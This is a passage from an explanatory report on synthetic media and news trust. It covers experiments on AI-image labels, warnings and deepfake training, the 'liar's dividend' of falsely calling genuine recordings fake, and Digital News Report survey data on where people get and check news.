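People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, whichever picture they had seen. They also rated the outlet as less accurate, less trustworthy and lower in quality. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive demand, but they could not assign beliefs at random, and they asked about the picture only after people had decided about the newsletter. A reader who already disliked the outlet might turn down its newsletter and also assume its picture was AI-generated.

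To get round this, Adena and colleagues used the label as an instrument, meaning a source of random variation in whether people believed the picture was AI-generated. Adding a label to the AI picture raised the share of people who believed this by about 10 percentage points, relative to the effect of adding a credit to the real photograph. The estimated effect of this belief on the outlet's perceived quality was negative and statistically significant. The estimated effect on demand for the newsletter was also negative, but too imprecise to support a conclusion. Both estimates assume that the label affected people only through what they believed about the picture, but one participant wrote that the label had led them to assume AI had written the whole article.

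The results of the two experiments are consistent if readers care whether an outlet keeps fakes out. In Campante and colleagues' model, fakes help an outlet that keeps most of the noise out of its own reporting. The *Süddeutsche* readers had little reason to think their paper was letting fakes through, but many readers in Adena and colleagues' experiment thought The Conversation had just published one, often wrongly. An honest outlet can therefore lose readers who wrongly suspect it of publishing fakes. A photographer's credit, the traditional sign of an authentic picture, did little to prevent this.

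### Warnings and training

Most people learn about synthetic media from general warnings, not from a newspaper's quiz. In November 2023, *Echoes of Doubt* divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story, in this case about a court convicting Vladimir Putin of war crimes. The second watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the third watched nothing. All three groups then judged eight news items, four real and four AI-generated.

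Most viewers of the Putin video said it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore". They called more items fake than people who had watched nothing, by the equivalent of about four percentage points. They did this for both real and false items, and were no better at telling them apart. The art video had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than the article's title suggests. The result comes from a regression that treats about 7,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave eight of them, so the finding looks more certain than it is. When the researchers instead calculated each person's overall tendency to answer "fake", the three groups did not differ reliably.

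*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger set of experiments that supports the general point. The experiments included 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants either saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage about misinformation, or were in a control group. They then rated the accuracy of several true and false statements from 1 to 4.

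In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician responsible lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. News coverage that warned about misinformation without saying how common it is lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 and in true ones by 0.13. In Poland, such coverage made people worse at telling true statements from false ones. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant.

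Whether these trade-offs are worthwhile depends on how much of what people see is false. If losing a point of belief in true claims does as much harm as losing a point of belief in false claims does good, the American fact-checks are beneficial on balance only when more than about 23 per cent of the claims a person meets are false. For the news coverage, the figure is about 47 per cent. Hoes and colleagues argue that most people meet far more reliable news than misinformation, so a small rise in scepticism about everything can do more harm than a larger drop in belief in falsehoods does good.

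These effects may be brief. All of them had disappeared when Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later. But people are warned more than once, and weekly warnings might have a lasting effect that a single warning does not.

Most of the posts did not change how far people trusted journalists, scientists, fact-checkers or other institutions. This does not conflict with the drop in trust at the *Süddeutsche*, because Hoes and colleagues had fewer than 300 Americans in each group and could have detected a fall only if it were roughly three times as large as the one Campante and colleagues found for a typical outlet. Hoes and colleagues disclosed in an *Author Correction* (2024) that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had helped to fund the work and that one of them worked for a consulting firm.

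Practice seems to work better than warnings. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, including a game, an explanation of how AI makes deepfakes, and repeated practice with feedback. The lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in the real ones. Feedback on particular images gives people a reason to doubt some pictures more than others, whereas a warning that fakes exist gives them a reason to doubt everything.

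Examining a picture closely before judging its headline may make people slightly less likely to believe false news. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, asked 212 Americans to rate how realistic and surprising a set of pictures were, and how well each supported its headline, before rating how much they believed the headlines. Their belief in the false headlines averaged 4.1 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for 150 people who had not rated the pictures first. Belief in the true headlines was about 4.8 in both groups. Guo and colleagues call the result preliminary and want further research because the effect is small. The two groups were also recruited separately. Every false headline in the experiment came with an AI picture and every true one with a real photograph, so distrusting odd-looking pictures would have led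 people to the right answer. This may help less outside the laboratory, where people also attach genuine photographs to false stories.

Training matters for concentration because people who can spot fakes themselves have less need of a newspaper or an AI assistant to do it for them. But lessons teach people to recognise current fakes, and in Epoch AI's data people spotted images from recent generators much less often than images from early ones. A lesson that adds 13 points this year may add less when the generators improve.

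### What viewers infer from a label

Labels instead let viewers rely on whoever attached them. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 7,579 Americans, using real posts with AI-generated pictures that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

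In the first experiment, the label's wording mattered, with "AI-generated" lowering belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" lowering it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share a post. But every picture in these experiments was both artificial and misleading, so more suspicion was always an improvement. The experiments therefore can't show whether labels would also make people doubt a true story with a labelled picture, or more readily believe pictures without labels.

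Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, filled both gaps. They showed 1,354 people news posts that combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made pictures. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI pictures, as Wittenberg and colleagues had found. But labels also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Participants treated the label as a judgement of the claim, although it only described the picture's origin.

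Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier work by Pennycook and colleagues, who found a similar effect with fact-checking labels and called it the "implied truth effect". When some stories carry a warning, readers trust the others more because they assume that somebody has checked them.

Viewers can reasonably treat a missing label as some evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose that half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and that the platform labels 60 per cent of those and none of the real ones. Of every 100 pictures, 70 are unlabelled, and 20 of those are AI-generated, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated falls from 50 per cent to 29 per cent. If the platform labels only 10 per cent of the AI-generated pictures, the chance falls only to 47 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on how many AI-generated pictures the platform misses, which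 viewers have little way of knowing. Even if the platform labelled every AI-generated picture, a missing label would not show whether an old photograph had a false caption.

What a missing label implies also varies by app. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) follows one AI image with Content Credentials attached across five social networks. LinkedIn automatically displayed a small "Cr" icon that opened the provenance record. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the poster chose to disclose that the image was AI-generated. On those four platforms, a missing label may only mean that the poster didn't disclose this, and people who want to deceive are the least likely to do so.

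People do not always act on labels. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. Of those readers, 92 per cent believed the label, but it did not change how far the message persuaded them or how accurate they thought it was. However, Altay and Gilardi, cited by Wittenberg and colleagues, found that an AI label made people doubt even true headlines, because they assumed that AI had made up the whole story. The results probably differ because readers can weigh an argument for themselves but have to take a headline on trust. If so, labels will matter most for photographs, recordings and breaking news, where people have little else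 to judge by.

These experiments used simple AI labels. Content Credentials hold more information and can also authenticate real photographs, which creates two further risks. The first, described in the review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), is that people take a genuine record as proof of what the picture seems to show. According to the review, how people interpret the label depends on its wording, its placement and how the display treats files without credentials. The second risk is that people who get used to a mark on authentic photographs may become suspicious of real images without one, such as a bystander's video of a police beating.

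Nobody seems to know yet how large this second risk is. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers labeled some faces as AI-generated and others as human-made and recorded viewers' brain activity. Both labels produced a stronger early response than no label, and the two responses did not clearly differ, so at that stage viewers seem to have reacted more to the presence of a label than to its meaning. The researchers say studies still need to test whether a "human-made" label lowers confidence in pictures without one.

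A platform that labels pictures therefore also influences what people believe about the pictures it doesn't label. This is a form of concentration among verifiers, and it can grow even if people trust and use newspapers as much as before.

### Which predictions the experiments can tell apart

When people believe less news, they may be relying more on sources they trust or becoming distrustful of all sources. Researchers can tell these apart only if they record which sources people stopped believing. Participants in Hoes and colleagues' study judged statements without a source, and *Echoes of Doubt* reports results pooled across all news items, so neither study can separate the two predictions.

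The *Süddeutsche* trial comes closest, because Campante and colleagues measured trust in several outlets and use of one of them. Trust fell by similar amounts for a quality newspaper, a tabloid and TikTok, which on its own would suggest general distrust. But visits to the *Süddeutsche* rose and cancellations fell, which is evidence against a general retreat from news, at least among heavy readers of a good newspaper. Light readers became more worried but did not read more of it, and the trial cannot show whether they came to distrust news in general, changed little or moved to other sources.

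Showing that little changed is hard because the effects worth looking for are small. Adena and colleagues found flat averages, but their results are compatible with a shift of several points in either direction. They had about 700 people in each group and would have needed about 25,000 to detect a 1.2-point change in newsletter demand, the size of the *Süddeutsche*'s gain in subscriber retention.

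None of these experiments tests whether trust scatters, because none gave participants the chance to ask a friend or watch a favourite commentator, or recorded whether they did. Campante and colleagues found that trust in X, Instagram and TikTok fell, but a person can distrust TikTok and still believe a particular creator on it.

An experiment that could distinguish all four predictions would warn a random half of a large and varied sample about synthetic media, repeatedly over several months. With participants' consent, it would record every news site, channel, chat group and AI assistant they used. The researchers could then compare the two halves on the effective number of sources and the total amount of reading and checking. A flight would lower the effective number of sources, scattering would raise it, and general distrust would lower the total amount of reading and checking. The second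 *Süddeutsche* trial is big enough to detect small shifts, but it measured only visits and subscriptions to the *Süddeutsche*.

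## When genuine recordings are called fake

The *Süddeutsche* quiz and the Canadian warning video made people doubt pictures in general, but a politician caught on a genuine recording wants people to doubt that particular one. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of falsely calling such a recording fake. Their article appeared in the *California Law Review* in 2019, a year after the term had reached the press. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) explain in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that people recorded in misconduct used to have little choice but to admit it. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, they can deny it and sound believable. Nobody has to make a fake for this to work, and Chesney and Citron expected it to work better as people learned more about deepfakes.

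The harm here is incorrect rejection, or disbelief in something true. In the earlier example of a mayor filmed taking a bribe, the video alone left a viewer 93 per cent sure of his guilt when convincing fakes were rare and 56 per cent sure when they were common. If the mayor calls the video a fake, and innocent mayors always do this while guilty ones do it half the time, her confidence should fall from 93 to 86 per cent when fakes are rare and from 56 to 38 per cent when they are common. A guilty mayor therefore benefits more from the same denial when fakes are common.

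If guilty mayors notice this and start denying every time, a denial no longer distinguishes them from innocent ones, so a careful viewer should ignore it and stay at 56 per cent. An innocent mayor framed by a deepfake then gains nothing by saying so. In the long run, denial itself helps liars only if people give it more weight than it deserves. Experiments are needed to show whether they do.

### What a false claim of fakery earns

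*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on this question. The five experiments ran between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal over offensive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed the story was misinformation.

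The researchers wrote two versions of the false claim. One appealed to uncertainty, saying there is so much misinformation that nobody can know what is true. The other rallied supporters against opponents who would say anything to hurt the politician. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. The table gives the gain in this index, in standard deviations, compared with the politician staying silent.

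| False claim | Scandal reported in text, four experiments | Scandal on video, February 2021 | Scandal on video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.17 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.21 | no clear gain | 0.14 |

For written reports, a politician's false claim raised support by enough to matter in an election. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false claim. Claims that blamed opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party.

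It is less clear that the claims worked by making people disbelieve the story. Three of the experiments found no clear effect on belief. In the last, which asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, the share who believed the politician had said them fell from 44 per cent to about 36. Some participants may have liked a politician who fought back, whether or not they thought the story was true.

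The evidence for a liar's dividend that depends on fakes is weakest in the third experiment, which compared a claim of uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim of uncertainty earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, and the plain denial earned 0.05 more than the apology. The plain denial's advantage over the apology could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two denials. Politicians have always lied about scandals, and a plain denial may work nearly as well as a claim of uncertainty. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may themselves work better now that people know how much is false, which their design could not test. A researcher could test this by reminding a random half of participants about deepfakes before showing them any politician's response.

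Claims of fakery mostly failed when the evidence was a video, which the researchers attribute to people thinking video is harder to fake. Other features of the experiments may have contributed. Participants found half of the videos somewhat familiar, as Grohmann and colleagues note, and people tend to believe what they have come across before. The politicians also had to make a stronger claim to deny a video, alleging that somebody had made a deepfake, whereas they only had to say that a written story was false.

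The researchers also cropped the news banners out of the videos, so participants could not see which broadcaster had shown them. This was sensible for their purposes, but it meant the experiments could not test whether a genuine video holds up better against a false denial when a reputable outlet vouches for it. That is the most important question for the hypothesis of a flight to trusted sources, and the later German experiment did not test it either.

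Schiff and colleagues expected the false claims to reduce trust in the media, but found no fall. Trust was already low, at 23 to 33 per cent among participants who saw no claim, and each experiment alone was too small to detect a modest change. Combining the four estimates for the claim of uncertainty, weighted by precision, gives a fall of 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.01. A single claim is therefore unlikely to cause a fall as large as the 0.09 on the *Süddeutsche* trial's index, but this does not rule out a slow erosion from hundreds of claims.

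In the second experiment, a fact-check removed the benefit. Participants who read the politician's claim followed immediately by a statement rejecting it were no more supportive than people who had seen no reply. This evidence is thin, because the benefit was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely distinguishable from zero. Fact-checks may do less for honest politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) found that corrections did not fully repair the damage an actual deepfake had done to its target.

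### Evidence from after 2022

The last of these experiments took place in November 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video from a prompt. In *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a summary of the research for the academic network EGAP, Williamson therefore warns against assuming that video still protects the truth as well as it did then. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in the first experiment to 8 per cent in the fourth, the only one in which a false claim worked against video. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the researchers suggest that such claims may become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. However, the fourth experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and used a different panel of participants, either of which could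 explain the result.

In a newer test in early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

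Participants rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7 after the false deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. They were also more inclined to think the clip was manipulated after the claim, by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. As in the American experiments, trust in the media did not change. Even people who had read Phelan's supposed apology rated his genuine clip at 4.1 on the manipulation scale, where 4 meant undecided. Much of the doubt about the clip apparently existed without any denial.

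But this does not overturn the American result for video, because Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology rather than with silence. Apologizing for being drunk at work is a confession, which may itself have lowered the ratings. Consistent with this, the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the lie's advantage (0.20 of 1.22 points). The participants were also mostly students who could not vote for either politician. The experiment shows that lying can work better than confessing even when there is a video. It is still unclear whether lying now works better than silence, and none of the experiments here used people who had lived with the generators of 2025 and 2026.

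### Who settles a real dispute

Researchers know that the clip in their experiment is genuine, but in a live dispute somebody has to find out, soon enough to matter, whether a recording is genuine, and other people have to believe the answer.

Sometimes people who were there can say whether a recording is real, without a detector. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Donald Trump's team had indicated that a video of items being thrown from the White House was real, and that Trump had then called it AI-generated. *CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated political video, cites the report. The public had to choose between two conflicting statements from the same White House.

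The dispute over the October 2026 riots in France was harder to settle because it did not concern a particular clip. Protests over living costs turned into rioting and looting in Paris and other cities, and Trump blamed Muslim migrants without evidence. On 21 October, four days after the main protests, President Emmanuel Macron complained of foreign manipulation and said AI-generated images had shown scenes that "never actually happened in France". He did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report.

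News organisations had been more specific, and some had been quicker. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter commentary, collects their reporting. Reuters had documented fires and clashes with the police as they happened. By 19 October, *Le Monde* had described real livestreams of looting circulating alongside allegedly AI-generated pictures, including one of a demonstrator in a Pink Panther costume and one of an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped. The German broadcaster ZDF also examined fake and misleading images.

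Macron was therefore probably right that some of the images were fake, and there is no evidence that he was dismissing a genuine recording. His remark still illustrates a version of the liar's dividend that is hard to counter. A fact-checker can examine a specific clip but not "AI-generated images" in general, and anyone who would rather not believe a genuine video of a burning street can assume it is one of the fakes he meant. Popular AI proposes that officials who call something fake should name the clip, explain how they know and correct themselves if they are wrong.

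AI-generated images and videos circulated in large numbers during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, but in one prominent dispute, genuine footage was called old rather than AI-generated. On the first day, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 160 children and five staff members. Several posts claimed that videos of the scene were old footage from Afghanistan or Pakistan. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* describes how Factnameh, its Persian-language fact-checking service, began checking within hours and traced key footage to the school. Other news outlets then cited Factnameh's findings.

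So did Grok, the AI chatbot on X. According to ASL19, Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second, reaching a total of 560 in 17 languages by 8 April. ASL19 has an interest in showing that its work reaches people, and a mention in a reply does not mean that the person who asked was persuaded. Grok also sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. On the school, though, it mostly repeated what human fact-checkers had already found.

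Confirming that the footage came from Minab did not settle who had fired the missile, which people also disputed. Some used unrelated material to argue that an Iranian missile had gone astray. A video of a damaged school does not necessarily show where the missile came from, so a viewer could accept Factnameh's finding about the location and still dispute who fired it, which mattered more to her.

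### What people accepted in Sudan

The evidence from Sudan's civil war about who accepted the answers is better, although it dates from 2023 and 2024. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines several disputed recordings from the war between the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group.

In mid-2023 somebody leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men expressing controversial views about the 2018 revolution and prominent political leaders. Ardol tried to collect the liar's dividend by posting on X that his opponents had made the recording with AI. Investigations later found it authentic, but the public had already rejected his claim. Of the 105 most-liked replies to his post, 91 per cent disputed what he said and only 2 per cent accepted it.

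Many of those who rejected the claim that the recording was fake argued that AI could not yet have produced three people talking over one another, with local slang and private jokes. Others relied on what they already thought of Ardol, and one told him that he was not important enough for anybody to fake. These listeners could draw on their knowledge of the language and the people involved, which a detector would not have had. Better voice generators would weaken the argument about overlapping speech, but not the one about private jokes, unless the forger knew the jokes.

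The same public did much worse at judging footage of Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who leads the Rapid Support Forces. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that he was dead and dismissed later footage of him as showing an AI fake, a double or even a robot. Well-known politicians endorsed the rumour. Deepfake detection contradicted it, but in a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, 53 per cent of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing that he was dead thought the video was real. The rest rejected it or were unsure.

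Ardol tried to use one story to support the other. He wrote that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased", which Mohamed reads as a reference to Hemedti.

Mohamed's explanation is motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one wants to believe. Many Sudanese who disliked Ardol believed the recording that embarrassed him, while many who wanted Hemedti dead disbelieved the recordings that showed him alive. Replies to an actual fake are consistent with this. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared a voice recording, which Beam Reports found to be AI-generated, of Sudan's army commander apparently ordering an attack on civilians. About 82 per cent of the most-liked replies distrusted the post, but the most common reason they gave was distrust of Gould, and only about a tenth of the reasons concerned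 AI.

Replies on X are a poor sample of a country where many people are offline, and liked replies favour whichever side has more supporters on the platform. Mohamed also used a single label for distrust of the recording and distrust of the story around it. But American experiments found a similar pattern. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports on a 2020 study with 5,724 participants, who were more likely to doubt a scandal when it hurt their own party, whatever form the evidence took. Schiff and colleagues found that false claims moved supporters of both parties in the same direction. The two results are compatible, because partisans may start with very different views of a scandal and still each move a little when the politician denies it.

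If this explanation is right, more verification may help less than the fact-checking result in the American experiments suggests. Participants in those experiments read an unattributed fact-check about a politician who had left office. In Sudan, people often accuse fact-checkers of bias, and official sources have not always deserved trust. Mohamed describes how national television spread an AI-generated recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians, even though its origin was already public. A viewer who remembers that can reasonably doubt a broadcaster's verdict.

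### Why a real video is harder to vouch for

Some fakes are easy to expose. In October 2026 the American fact-checking site Lead Stories examined a popular clip of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a motorway barrier. Its article *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking tool found a hidden watermark showing that OpenAI's software had made the video. A commercial detector rated it 92.7 per cent likely to be AI-generated. The article appeared six days after the post, but the evidence would convince almost anyone.

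No equivalent exists for most genuine footage. A missing watermark may only mean that a forger used another company's tool, and a detector may miss a fake. Defending the Minab videos meant matching them to the place, and defending the Ardol recording meant showing that the voices and the conversation were real. This work takes local knowledge, languages and contacts, so it depends on few people. Factnameh is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network, the main accrediting body for fact-checkers. Beam Reports is the only Sudanese member of Meta's fact-checking programme, which places labels on Facebook posts.

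False claims of fakery can therefore concentrate trust in verifiers even where they don't increase trust in newspapers. Each claim gives people who want the truth a reason to consult whoever can do the matching, and in a small language or a war zone there may be only one such organisation. People who ask a chatbot may rely on that organisation's work without knowing it. People can also ignore its findings, as nearly half of those who saw Hemedti alive ignored the evidence that he was.

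### How often people use the tactic

These disputes cannot show how common false claims of fakery are, because they are not a random sample. Journalists and researchers noticed them because the people involved were famous or the events were terrible. We would expect five documented cases if 50 people had faced damaging genuine recordings and one in ten had called theirs fake, but also if 5,000 people had faced such recordings and one in a thousand had called theirs fake.

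A collection of proven cases also misses the most successful lies, because a denial counts as false only after somebody has shown that the recording is genuine. Until then it remains an open question. Schiff and colleagues mention sex tapes that allegedly showed a Malaysian deputy minister and João Doria, a Brazilian governor, and say that people have disputed whether they were deepfakes. A collection of proven cases will therefore contain too many failed denials like Ardol's. It may also exaggerate how new the tactic is, because "it's AI" makes a better headline than an ordinary denial. In 2017, well before today's generators, the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos.

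Schiff and colleagues infer from the growing use of such claims that politicians find them effective. The evidence for that growth consists of examples, though, and politicians can be wrong about what works. Researchers could estimate the growth better by listing every damaging recording of a public official since about 2015 that a court, an official inquiry or the official's later admission confirmed as genuine. They could then count, for each year, how many the officials had first called fake. The list would leave out recordings that nobody ever confirmed, but it would show whether the share called fake has risen since fakes became easy to make.

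## Surveys of whom people trust and where they check

If synthetic media are pushing whole populations towards a few trusted sources, the effect should show up in annual surveys that ask people where they get their news and whether they believe it. The largest is the Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. For the 2026 edition, the polling company YouGov questioned 97,520 people online, about 2,000 in each of 48 markets, most of which are countries.

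According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 37 per cent of people think they can trust most news most of the time. This is the lowest figure since the institute began asking in 2015, and follows three years at 40 per cent. Trust fell significantly in 29 of the 48 markets. The share of people worried about what is real and what is fake in online news rose from 58 to 62 per cent, and the worry eased only in Brazil.

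Use of reputable outlets has fallen despite that rise in worry, which is evidence against a flight to trusted sources. News organisations' own websites and apps now reach 51 per cent of people each week, down 12 points since 2020, and 52 per cent watch television news, down 13 points. Social media and video networks, at 54 per cent, lead both for the first time, mainly because the other two have declined. The platforms' share has been roughly level since 2020.

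The share of people who are very or extremely interested in news also fell, from 59 per cent in 2021 to just under 46. Casual users, who have little interest in news and typically see it once a week, grew from 16 to 25 per cent of the sample. This resembles the overall drop in news use predicted under general distrust, but people can get bored with news and still believe it. The most engaged group shrank from 29 to 22 per cent, though its members still read and pay for news much as before. In the *Süddeutsche* trial, too, only the heavy readers visited more after the quiz.

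### Why familiar brands held up better

Trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better than trust in news overall. In the five countries where overall trust fell furthest, it fell much more than any single brand's rating. In the Philippines, which had one of the biggest drops, the fact-checking organisation VERA Files reports that 28 per cent trust news in general, while most of the brands in the survey score between the high 50s and the mid-60s. Most of those scores moved by three points or less in a year, although they are about three to ten points below their first recorded ratings.

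One reason for the gap is that the question about "most news" covers whatever a person thinks of as news, such as a stranger's video or a rival party's favourite channel. A person can therefore become more sceptical of news in general while trusting her own newspaper as much as before.

The Reuters Institute also points to the changing mix of sources. Only 22 per cent of people trust news on social media and 20 per cent trust news from chatbots, so average trust should fall as people get more of their news from these sources, even if nobody's opinion of any source changes.

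This effect is real but probably too small to explain the latest fall in trust. Suppose that 50 per cent of people trust news from established outlets, and that overall trust is an average weighted by where people mainly get their news. The share who mainly use social media and video networks rose from 22 to 30 per cent in five years. Moving 8 per cent of the public from a source with 50 per cent trust to one with 22 per cent trust lowers the average by 2.2 points (8 per cent of 28). That drop took five years, but trust fell by 3 points in the past year.

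The institute thinks the more likely explanation for this year's fall is growing worry about the information environment as a whole. It cites political instability, divisive elections, politicians' attacks on news outlets and journalists, and a wider loss of confidence in governments and other institutions. On this account, people distrust the information environment more than the newsrooms they know.

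The brands' resilience is only relative. NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands' trust levels* (2026) reports that most of the national US outlets in the Digital News Report lost trust. Trust in local television news, the most trusted category, fell from 59 to 56 per cent. YouGov's own survey of Americans about 48 outlets (2026) also found that trust had declined, while the ranking of the most and least trusted had barely changed. If trust were concentrating, the top outlets should be pulling away from the others.

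The gap in trust between familiar brands and news in general gives established outlets a relative advantage, as Campante and colleagues' model predicts for outlets that keep fakes out. But the wider public visits these outlets' sites less, even though it trusts familiar brands about as much as before. *Süddeutsche* readers, by contrast, used their paper more after coming to trust it slightly less. The fall in site visits may overstate how much less the public relies on established outlets, because people also watch broadcasters' clips on YouTube or Instagram, and the survey can't measure how much of their viewing there comes from established media.

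### Attention is concentrating where trust is low

A population can give most of its attention to a few companies without trusting any of them. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) counted six networks that each reached at least a tenth of people with news every week, compared with two a decade earlier. Facebook reached 36 per cent, YouTube 30, Instagram and WhatsApp 19 each, TikTok 16 and X 12. If these figures are treated as audience shares, the effective number of networks is about 5.3. But Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and counting owners instead brings the number down to about 2.6. (The figures measure how many people see any news on a network, not how long they spend there, so this is only a rough guide.)

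Attention has therefore spread across more apps, but a few companies still own those apps, and most people do not trust their feeds for news. The companies can change what people see even without that trust. Meta said in 2025 that it would show more news on Facebook, and the Reuters Institute thinks this may explain why use of Facebook for news recovered after years of decline. Such a recovery does not require users to trust Facebook more.

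Getting news from creators is one test of whether trust is scattering. In 2026, 27 per cent of people got news from individual creators who focus on it, or 46 per cent counting entertainers who sometimes discuss current affairs. Most people who follow creators also use other sources, and established online brands almost always reach a larger share of them than of the whole population. Only 13 per cent of people say news creators meet most or all of their news needs, and only 3 per cent say all. The 13 per cent is an average of figures that range from 2 per cent in the Netherlands to 34 per cent among English-speaking internet users in Nigeria.

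The public as a whole rates traditional outlets above creators for trustworthiness and impartiality, but people who get news from creators prefer creators on every quality in the survey, including those two. Trust therefore seems to have scattered among them, though they have not abandoned newspapers and broadcasters. Creators' audiences can also be very concentrated. In the 2025 survey, 22 per cent of Americans had come across the podcaster Joe Rogan discussing news in the previous week.

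Ten per cent of people used a chatbot for news each week in 2026, up from 7 per cent the year before, but use did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news. Overall, 20 per cent of people trust news from chatbots. This figure mostly reflects the views of people who don't use chatbots for news, 17 per cent of whom trust it, compared with 44 per cent of those who do. The survey cannot show whether people trust chatbots because they have used them, or use them because they already trusted them.

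### Where people say they would check

A person may get her news from TikTok and still look at the BBC when something seems wrong. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025) asked 97,055 people where they would usually go if they decided to check something important in online news that they suspected was false. They could choose several answers.

| Where people would go, per cent | Everyone | Under 35 | 35 and over | Low education | High education |
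|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A news source I trust | 38 | 36 | 39 | 29 | 46 |
| Official source, such as a government website | 35 | 37 | 34 | 25 | 43 |
| Search engine | 33 | 33 | 33 | 28 | 37 |
| Fact-checking website | 25 | 24 | 25 | 19 | 30 |
| Somebody I know and trust | 19 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| Comments from other users | 18 | 22 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Wikipedia | 17 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 19 |
| Social media or video network | 14 | 21 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
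| AI chatbot | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Trusted news outlets were the most common choice, but only 38 per cent of people chose them. Counting people who would look for traditional news outlets through a search engine or social media, the share who would rely on publishers rises to 43 per cent. Thirteen per cent did not know where they would go.

These answers are spread widely. By the same measure as before, the nine options are equivalent to 7.7 equal-sized ones. But each option covers many sources, so answers may be concentrated within an option. People who chose a trusted news source could name up to three. In Britain, 39 per cent of them named the BBC, followed by the *Guardian* with 10 per cent. In the United States, 11 per cent named CNN and 11 per cent named Fox News. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who wrote the chapter on these answers, says in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* that Americans,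 unlike the British, have no single point of reference across the political spectrum.

The BBC's lead applies only to the roughly 43 per cent of the British sample who got as far as choosing a news source, so about one Briton in six named the BBC. That is a large share for one institution, but most Britons did not name it.

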